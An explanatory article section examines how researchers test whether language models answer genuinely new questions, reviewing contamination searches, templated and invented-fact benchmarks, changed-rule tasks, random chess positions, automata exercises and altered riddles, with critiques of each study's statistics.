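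The training examples also included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the gain on the mysteries was about four or five points smaller, so some of the gain came from the solutions and not just from seeing the puzzles.

A further experiment used fewer duplicates, to imitate what a model would encounter in practice. On MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were duplicates, which gives a rate of 4 in 10,000 (0.4 × 0.001). Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to the murder mysteries by mixing four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than they did after training on clean data. For Olmo 3, the difference was 11.4 points, partly because the model trained on clean data got worse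 between the fifth and tenth passes.

The rate is natural only for problems like those in MBPP, which are beginner exercises of a kind many people write. The search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of the mysteries, so their natural rate may be close to zero. The rate for an odd question about everyday life could be at either end of this range. Spiesberger and colleagues list other limits. They had the resources to search only 1% of the main training text, they used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts few of a model's parameters, and the large companies' corpora may contain duplicates at a different rate. They also warn against reading the results as debunking models' abilities.

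### Models whose training data is secret

For most models, nobody outside the developer can run such a search. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 selected releases of models that anyone can download. For 27 of them, the developer had published the model but not the materials needed to reproduce it. The strongest models, from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are not available for download.

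One alternative is to give a model the beginning of a question and check whether it can supply the rest. Wu and colleagues tried this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact wording of the original, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Given the first 60% of each problem, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama 3.1-8B completed only 3.8%, so easily guessed endings don't explain the Qwen result. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen models, neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama 3.1-8B completed any.

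A model can complete a text that was never in its corpus, though. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages of 50 tokens that a model could finish from the first 25. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish about 40% of the passages. Many of these had near-copies in the data. When the researchers deleted everything that shared even five tokens in a row with a passage, the model could still finish about 1%, mostly predictable sequences such as counting in Roman numerals. A question with a near-copy in the data isn't new either, so only the predictable sequences would be wrongly taken for something already written.

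Failure to complete a question is weaker evidence. A model may have learned how to solve a problem without learning its wording, or may have seen only a reworded copy. The texts that models do complete also tend to occur very often. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with an Olmo model, many of the passages it completed came from software licences. A model is less likely to complete a puzzle that someone posted once on a forum.

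More persistent questioning can reveal more of what a model remembers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. GPT-5, which had the answers, spent up to 15 turns trying to get other models to reveal what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. Xu and colleagues had found only one of the 500 problems in their January 2025 web crawl, so a web search would not have predicted this result. But developers also train models on code repositories, which is where the bugs and their fixes came from.

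OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for which the same questioning had produced fewer and milder cases. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the benchmark's public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either growing skill or growing exposure to the problems would produce such a rise.

Another common test is to reword the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searches the web for the original wording and checks whether accuracy falls when the wording changes, as it should if the model memorized the original. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often get a paraphrase right after getting the original wrong, which memory of the original can't explain. Losing a single correct answer after rewording is therefore weak evidence of memorization. It would be better evidence if a model lost clearly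 more correct answers than it gained across many questions. Even that would show only whether the wording was familiar, because a paraphrase poses the same underlying problem.

### Questions from after the cutoff

The simplest precaution is to write the question after the model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its corpus. If the developer reports that date correctly and the model can't search the web during the test, the model can't have had access to a copy of the question. This is much better evidence than any search that the wording is new. First Proof went further by using problems from its authors' unpublished research.

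A newly written question can pose an old problem. Someone could write the pillowcase question this morning without ever having heard of the shirts, and the puzzle would still be an old one. Wu and colleagues' completion test can't detect this either, since a model that fails to complete a new problem may have been trained on a dozen others like it. Once the tester publishes the question, testers also can no longer assume that it is new to later models, as happened with the Winograd schemas.

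### Training data that models wrote

Some developers train on trillions of tokens that other models wrote. They often ask a model to rephrase existing pages or write variations on existing exercises, and such variations are semantic duplicates by design. *K2-Horizon* lists this kind of data as one way benchmark questions get into a corpus.

Duplicates are easy to make in bulk. For their experiments, Spiesberger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,500 new versions of 250 murder mysteries, keeping the logic needed to solve them. Olmo 3's main corpus contains relatively few rephrased texts, so they expect closed corpora to have more duplicates than they found.

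"Nobody has written about it" is a weaker guarantee than it was in 2013. Even if a question is missing from every web page and book, a company's private training data can contain a very similar one that a model wrote and perhaps no person has ever read. Neither searching the web nor asking experts whether they have seen the question can rule this out.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

One text is enough to refute the claim that nobody has written about a problem. If someone finds the puzzle about the shirts in a corpus, the question about the pillowcases poses a problem that isn't new, however many other searches have failed. The claim is false even if the text didn't help the model, perhaps because it lacks the answer or gives a wrong one.

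A search that finds nothing only makes novelty more probable, by an amount that depends on how good the search is. Suppose someone puts the probability that the corpus contains an equivalent text at p, and the search would find such a text with probability d. After an unsuccessful search, the first probability falls to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). If p is 50% and the search would find nine out of ten such texts, it falls to about 9%. With a filter that catches 6.5% of them, like the best one in Spiesberger and colleagues' comparison, it falls only to 48%. If an equivalent text would appear only once in the corpus, a perfect search of a random 1% sample leaves the probability at just under 50%.

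In practice, nobody knows d. The 6.5% is a share of the duplicates that an embedding search had already found, and that search may have missed texts like the orchestra puzzle, which share the reasoning but hardly any of the subject matter. Estimating how many such texts a search misses would require a better search for comparison. Writers can partly avoid this problem by making the answer depend on a word or rule they have just invented, because the case for novelty then rests on how they made the question.

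## Can a question be built so that no earlier text contains it?

A tester can limit the chance that a question is already in the training corpus, without searching the corpus, by picking the question at random. If the tester picks one of N equally likely questions and the corpus has room for at most M of them, the chance that it contains the chosen question is at most M/N. A corpus of 36 trillion tokens can't contain more than 3.6 × 10¹³ questions. If a question includes a random 20-digit number, the chance that such a corpus contains it is less than one in two million.

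This limit applies only to the part of the question that the tester picked at random. "What is this number plus one?" is an old problem, even if no earlier text contains the number. Testers have therefore also tried to use new combinations of elements, new facts, new rules, or new situations in which the rules apply.

### New names and numbers

The simplest method keeps an existing problem and replaces its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school arithmetic word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A made-up example is "{Name} shares {x} plums equally among {y} friends", where x must be a multiple of y so that the answer is a whole number. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 new sets of 100 questions.

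Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination, and proposed that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, scored almost as well on the new sets as on the original questions.

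Scores also varied between the new sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could explain it. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart.

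The 21 models also don't provide 21 independent pieces of evidence, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If these were slightly easier than the new ones, almost every model would do better on them. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that they were easier. The new questions contained larger numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in a similar range. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy, and the larger numbers accounted for four of these changes. With only 100 original questions, the retest can't rule out a drop in the other models, but it leaves little support for a general conclusion about reasoning.

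Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops, of up to 65%, after adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. That experiment tests a model's ability to ignore a distraction more than its ability to handle something new.

The method's main weakness is that every filled-in template is a semantic duplicate of a published problem, so only the wording is new. Even the wording stays new only while testers keep generating questions. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out that an earlier benchmark, mGSM-Symbolic, has no templates despite its name. It is a fixed set of translated questions, which can get into a corpus.

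### Random combinations

A tester can also combine familiar elements at random. For *SKILL-MIX* (2023), Yu, Kaur and colleagues listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring (a distracting irrelevant point), and 100 topics, such as sewing. They picked some skills and a topic at random, then asked a model for a short text on the topic that illustrated all the skills.

One item required three sentences about dueling that illustrated metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism, which is reasoning from what is true of most members of a group. In GPT-4's answer, a boastful duelist calls the fight a "dance with steel" and considers his victory as certain as an object falling to the ground. He reasons that he must be nimble because most renowned duelists are, and says that only uneven ground could make him lose. The answer had four sentences instead of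 three, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check its work.

The number of ways to choose five skills from 101 is

(101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 79,208,745.

With 100 topics, this makes 7,920,874,500 possible questions, which is still fewer than the number of sentences in a large corpus. Yu and colleagues estimated that RedPajama, a public corpus they used as a stand-in for GPT-4's secret one, has at most 50 billion sentences. Because the number of sentences (M) is larger than the number of questions (N), the M/N limit doesn't help, so they had to estimate how often the skills occur together.

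They had GPT-4 look for skills and topics in thousands of short passages from RedPajama. They then left out 17 skills that occurred in at least 5% of passages. On average, each of the remaining skills occurred in at most 1.44% of passages, and each topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the average number of passages that contain a given set of five skills and a given topic is at most

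0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × (5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.068.

So the corpus could contain at most about 6.8% of the combinations. Under the strictest grading, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, the other 5.2%, or about 43% of its successes, would be new. Yu and colleagues make the more cautious claim that at least a third of its correct answers were new combinations. For six skills, the corpus could contain only about 0.1% of the combinations and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%, so nearly all its successes would be new.

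The estimate for five skills depends heavily on the independence assumption, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If the skills occurred together 1.8 times as often as the assumption implies, the corpus could contain 12% of the combinations, and perhaps none of GPT-4's successes would be new. Five skills form ten pairs, and if each pair occurred together only 6% more often than by chance, and these effects multiplied, all five would occur together 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.8 times as often. Skills probably cluster, since a textbook on rhetoric or a list of fallacies covers many at once. A larger corpus would also contain more of the combinations, and GPT-4's may well have been larger than RedPajama.

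The 12% is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations and apparently dropped those with common skills afterwards. That would leave 39 on average, so GPT-4 probably succeeded on only about five. GPT-4 had three attempts at each combination and also graded the answers.

The estimate for six skills is more robust, because the corpus could contain all of GPT-4's successes only if the skills occurred together about 80 times as often as they would by chance.

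A sceptic could still object that every element is familiar, since each skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing. A writer can also illustrate several skills one after another without relating them. Yu and colleagues partly prevented this by allowing one sentence fewer than the number of skills, so that at least two skills usually have to share a sentence. But pairs of skills are not rare. By the same estimate, RedPajama could contain about 23,000 passages for an average pair of skills and a topic. GPT-4's successes suggest that it can combine familiar things in new ways, which is more than repeating a text, but they don't show that it can handle an unfamiliar element.

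### Invented facts

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented names, dates and quantities. In the versions of the Apollo program article, for example, a model reads about a program that never existed and answers the same questions about it. Rules keep each version coherent. If the original mentions fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Tighidet and colleagues checked that the invented people and places did not appear on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web.

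All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points overall. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.8 times as many errors. On questions that required reasoning and had answers that changed with the facts, the gap widened to between 6.5 and 8.1 points and was statistically significant for every model. The largest drop, 15.7 points, was for one small model on one type of question.

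Giving the real fact in place of the invented one explains little of the gap, since only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers on the reasoning questions matched the real fact. More reasoning did not remove the gap either. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 points at medium and high effort.

Some of the gap may come from memory helping on the real articles. Someone who knows about Apollo can check what they read against memory, or answer without reading carefully, which would raise their score on the real article even if they read the invented one just as well. Counting how often models answer the invented version with the real fact can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how much memory helps on the real version.

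Although the invented names are almost certainly new, the text around them is not. A passage about a costly government program to land people on another world would still resemble the article on Apollo, whatever names it used. The comparison does show that the models depended little on familiar facts, since even the weakest model kept most of its accuracy without them.

### Changed rules

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one rule changed. The best-known collection is the set of 11 in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). One is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. In 45 + 37, for example, five plus seven is twelve, which is one nine and three, so the last digit is 3, with 1 to carry. Four plus three plus one is eight, so the answer is 83. The pattern answer is 82, as in ordinary arithmetic, so this is a diverging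 question. Other tasks use a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

A model might fail because it has ignored the new rule, so each task comes with an easier question to check this. For base 9, the question is which number comes after 38, and a model that has understood the rule should answer 40.

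GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but much worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. People would probably show a similar gap, because they have practised addition in base 10 for years, so a gap is not evidence that someone lacks a general understanding of addition.

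These rules are not new, and Wu and colleagues did not intend them to be. Base 9 appears in textbooks, and the chess variant is real. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further and randomly redefines the four arithmetic signs for each GSM8K problem. The plus sign might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so that 5 + 20 = 23. No text is likely to contain the same problem with the same four definitions. But the result no longer fits the story in the problem. Someone who has 20 more marbles than a friend with five has 25 marbles, whatever the plus sign means. Such a question tests whether a model can follow definitions, and reasoning from the situation would give the wrong answer.

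### New names for logical operators

Changing a familiar rule creates a conflict with habit, which *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) mostly avoids by giving operators made-up names. One such operator, BLIF, makes "A BLIF B" true only if A is true and B is false. Each question gives a table defining the operator, the values of the letters, and an expression to evaluate, such as (A BLIF B) BLIF C. If A is true and B and C are false, then A BLIF B is true, and so is the whole expression.

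On chains of five operations, GPT-4o was right 99.5% of the time with both the made-up names and standard operators such as AND and OR. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 98.5% with the made-up names and 97.5% with the standard ones, and o3-mini scored 100% with both. Two open models did worse with the made-up names, QwQ-32B by 6 points and Llama 3.1 70B by 11. With eight or nine operations, Llama's gap grew to 28 points.

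The models needed enough tokens to work out the answer. TARN is true only if both inputs are false. On chains of two TARNs, GPT-4o wrote five tokens on average and was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On chains of three, it wrote 321 tokens and was right 98% of the time. When Rao and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, accuracy with unfamiliar operators fell by 30 to 54 points. Even when GPT-4o was equally accurate with familiar and unfamiliar names, it wrote more with the unfamiliar ones. On chains of five, it averaged 343 tokens with the made-up names and 141 with the standard ones.

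Better models may partly explain why models followed new rules more successfully in the 2026 study than in the 2023 one, but the tests also differ. The plus sign in a base-9 sum suggests the base-10 answer, while the made-up operator "BLIF" suggests almost no answer. When a made-up operator did resemble a standard one, Claude sometimes answered as if it were the standard one. DREM, for example, is true if both inputs are the same. On chains of two DREMs, Claude made 14 errors, all of which matched the answers that AND would have given.

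The tester can invent new names for two-input logical operators, but the operators themselves are already known. A truth table for two inputs has four rows, so only 2⁴ = 16 operators are possible, and logicians have described them all. TARN, for example, is usually called NOR.

On chains of seven, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors, and in every one it carried out the steps correctly and then gave the opposite answer. When asked in a new conversation what the last step had produced, it gave the right value all 31 times. A tester who scored only the final answers would have wrongly concluded that it could not apply the operators.

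### Chess positions that no game would produce

The rules of chess appear in countless texts, but nearly all of its roughly 10⁴³ possible positions appear in none. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to vary how familiar a question is without changing the rules. They asked models for the best move in three kinds of position, with 500 of each:

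- Openings: positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Random moves: positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side and absent from the database.
- Random placement: both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

A typical set of 22 pieces has more than 10³⁰ possible placements, so the chance that a corpus contains a particular one is negligible. Unlike the estimate for *SKILL-MIX*, this one doesn't depend on what people tend to write about.

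In one random placement, White is in check, and the best move is to take the king out of danger. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning missed the check and illegally captured a piece with its knight. With moderate reasoning, it identified the check but chose a legal move that loses the game. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves. The two models from other companies ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

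| Model | Openings | Random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

The OpenAI models' moves are in a notation that gives the start and target squares, and the others are in standard chess notation. Claude's last figure is partly due to a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers. Excluding those answers, the figure is 54.3%.

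Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that models don't apply the rules reliably outside familiar positions. Because the rules are the same in every position, they argue that a player who knows them should get slower in strange positions but not break the rules more often.

Their data weakens this argument. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random placements but only 0.4% of the openings. A player in check may only make moves that end the check, so many normally legal moves become illegal. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random placements with a check and 0.9% of those without one, so nearly all its illegal moves came from a weakness in dealing with checks. Checks don't fully explain the weaker models' results, since GPT-4o's illegal-move rate without a check still rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% with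 random placement.

The quality of the moves also fell. Chess programs measure, in hundredths of a pawn, how much a move worsens the player's position. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 12 per move in openings and 299, roughly the value of a bishop, in random placements. But the positions also varied in difficulty for Leela Chess Zero, a specialized program that learned by playing against itself. Its average loss ranged from about 4 in one kind of position to 54 in another, although it never made an illegal move. Leela's practice games also start from the normal opening position, so its losses don't reflect difficulty alone.

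### Automata that no textbook describes

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time. It has a fixed number of states and moves between them after each letter according to a table. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of certain states. Designing such machines is a common exercise for computer science students. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) compared 90 exercises from public sources with 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new exercises by hand. For the other 120, they generated machines at random, worked out algebraically which strings each one accepts, and asked models to build a machine from that description.

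GPT-5.1 solved 84.2% of the public exercises but only 20.7% of the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.0% to 29.3%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 89.5% to 59.1%. All three had answered every factual question about automata correctly. Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the models having memorized familiar problems.

Their example suggests another explanation, which is that the new exercise is harder. In the public exercise, the machine has to accept strings of *a*s and *b*s in which the third letter from the end is *a*. In the new one, the fourth letter from the end must be *a*, and no *a* may come after a double *b*. All three models solved the first and failed the second. Shelat and colleagues describe the two as requiring similar reasoning, but the second machine is much larger. The first needs eight states to track which of the last three letters were *a* (2³ = 8). The second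 needs at least 17, because it has to track one more letter as well as double *b*s. More states mean more table entries to get right, and one wrong entry can make the whole answer wrong.

Shelat and colleagues classed 41% of the new exercises as hard. For the generated exercises, this generally meant machines with at least 13 states. They did not grade the public exercises this way, so they offer no comparison between new and old exercises of equal size.

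The set-up may have lowered the scores too. The published script limits answers to 4,000 tokens and does not choose a reasoning setting. OpenAI says GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, so it probably answered without any. Grok, which had by far the best score, was a reasoning version. Gemini's score rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when the prompt guided it through four standard methods of construction, a gain that memorization of the public exercises can't easily explain.

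### Unfamiliar or just harder?

In each of these studies, a drop in accuracy could mean that the new questions were less familiar or that they were harder. The new arithmetic problems had larger numbers, the strange chess positions had more checks, and the new automata probably had more states. People would also find many of these harder, even if they had never seen either the old or the new questions.

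To separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty, a tester needs familiar questions that are as hard as the new ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy familiar questions right, 60% of hard familiar ones and 55% of hard new ones. Of the 35-point drop between easy familiar and hard new questions, 30 points come from difficulty and only five from novelty. A tester without the 60% figure might attribute the whole drop to memorization. *LPDS* (2026) uses the *GSM-Symbolic* templates to vary difficulty while keeping the logic of each problem fixed, which would be one way to match questions by difficulty. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues suggest using rare positions that could arise in play, matched to familiar ones by the pieces on the board and the number of legal moves.

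Another approach is to change one feature at a time. Rao and colleagues renamed the standard operator XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true, to ZENT. They kept its truth table the same, so any drop in score had to come from the name. Llama scored between 92% and 96% with ZENT on chains of eight and nine, but only about 66% with the made-up operators, so strange names were not its main problem. The made-up operators may have been less familiar or harder to apply repeatedly, and the test can't separate these possibilities.

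Testers can also check the effect of length separately. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models did worse on problems with additional clauses, but those clauses make problems longer as well as more complex. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a control that adds harmless filler to the original problems to make them just as long. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points when models answered directly and 1.6 points when they reasoned first, so length alone explains little of the drop.

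Testing people on the same questions would also help. Pleiss and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models, but they cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan. In it, novices and experts looked for checks on a board that had letters instead of the usual symbols. The players were slower than with the symbols but still made errors less than 1% of the time. This result supports the claim that people can apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar displays, but the experiment tested only one simple judgment, and the letters were less familiar than the positions.

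A success on new questions needs less of this work, as long as the new questions are at least as hard as the familiar ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in the 500 positions from random play, although none of these positions were in the database and checks were more common in them than in the openings. Extra difficulty would have made illegal moves more likely, so it can't explain why there were none.

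## What happens when a famous puzzle is changed so that its known answer is wrong?

A tester can make a new question by changing a few words of a famous puzzle so that the well-known answer no longer fits. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse is probably answering the old riddle instead of the new one.

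Testers usually have to predict which answer a model would give if it relied on word patterns, and their prediction can be wrong. With a famous puzzle, that answer is the known solution to the original. It also matters less whether the altered version is completely new, because even if someone has posted it before, the training corpus almost certainly contains far more copies of the original.

### Riddles with the trick removed

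In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote an altered version of each that needs only a literal reading. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there must be four people.

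The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 people at Princeton University, who each answered three originals and three altered riddles. The table gives the percentage of right answers. The last column gives the percentage of original riddles that each model could complete almost word for word when given the beginning.

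| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles finished from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | – |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
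| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |

The models did better than the people on the original riddles but worse on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception and rarely looked for tricks that weren't there.

These scores count as correct some answers that the researchers had not intended but judged logically valid. In the version of the cowboy riddle they tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night, and a model was marked correct for saying that his horse was called Sunday and that he left on a Monday. That riddle, the paper's main example, therefore does little to distinguish between the two explanations. Under stricter scoring, people got 36.7% of the originals and 77.4% of the altered riddles right, and the models still scored lower on the altered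 riddles than on the originals.

The human scores show that the altered riddles are fair questions, but they don't show that people would resist a famous answer. Fascendini and colleagues left out the eight answers from participants who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no remembered answer to resist. People do make similar mistakes with texts they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. A closer comparison would use people who had learned the 30 original riddles beforehand.

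### What remembering a riddle does

To test whether memorization caused the errors, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Others had used this method to look for contamination. Models that completed more riddles also scored higher on the originals, but that could simply mean that better models are better at both tasks.

Comparing riddles with one another is more informative. The researchers measured how closely each model reproduced each riddle, and allowed for differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the altered version. If a model would otherwise get an altered riddle right half the time, this lowers its chances to about 43%. The effect is modest, but its direction is hard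 to explain unless the models were relying on memory. If they remembered some riddles better only because those riddles were simpler, they should also have done better on the altered versions.

But a model can remember a riddle and still avoid the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished the same share of riddles from memory, but Gemini got 86% of the altered ones right and Claude 35%. Collections of altered puzzles had been on the web for at least a year, and Gemini may have learned from them not to rely on a riddle's familiar answer. It also got 96% of the originals right, so it was not simply reading every riddle literally.

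According to the paper, no model used extended reasoning, but the researchers explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Google's Pro models normally reason by default, so Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro may both have done so here. If they did, reasoning alone does not explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47% of the altered riddles right.

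### Earlier altered stories and puzzles

The psychologist Tomer Ullman used the method in 2023 on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In a standard story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

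A model that isn't following the old story could still make this mistake if it fails to infer that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) tested this by adding to the stories the inferences that people make without being told. Models then did significantly better, so some of the original failures may have come from one missing step rather than an inability to reason about beliefs.

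In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles. They changed each one just enough to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't. Divided by 3, the starting counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder, so the three remainders always stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and have the same remainder.

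The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the whole island could become maroon, but it adapted the remainder argument without mentioning the obvious pairing. It found that remainders did not rule out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible. That does not follow, because something that one argument fails to rule out may still be impossible. In 38 of its 97 solutions, o1 included material from the original puzzle, and six of those still had the right answer.

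All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles than on the much harder originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and the best model, o3, from 87.6% to 74.2%.

Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a different setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea, and whenever fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. Every model did better on these versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The rewritten questions were no easier to work out, so this is good evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzles caused some of the errors. The resemblance does not explain all of them, since GPT-4o still got nearly half of the rewritten questions wrong. Two language models also did most of the rewriting, and they may have made some questions clearer.

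### Does more reasoning help?

Several comparisons suggest that models do better on changed puzzles when they write out their reasoning, which gives them more opportunity to notice the change. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. The reasoning model o3 got 59.7% of them right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. But o3 is also newer, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

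Testing the same model with reasoning on and off is more informative. Jang, Kim and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), using 80 altered puzzles based on ten classic ones. Yan, Xu and colleagues tested two models this way in *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), using 158 altered problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. The table gives the percentage of altered puzzles each model got right.

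| Model | Study | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jang and colleagues | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Jang and colleagues | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Jang and colleagues | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jang and colleagues | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yan and colleagues | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yan and colleagues | 21.4 | 23.8 |

Reasoning made almost no difference in three of these comparisons and lowered the score considerably in the other three. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten underlying puzzles, and a few that reasoning models happen to get wrong could produce a large drop.

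One of the ten puzzles asks how many rabbits there will be if each pair produces another pair every month, and its usual answer is the Fibonacci numbers. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A model answered this correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, it decided that the correct answer was too trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and answered with the Fibonacci numbers.

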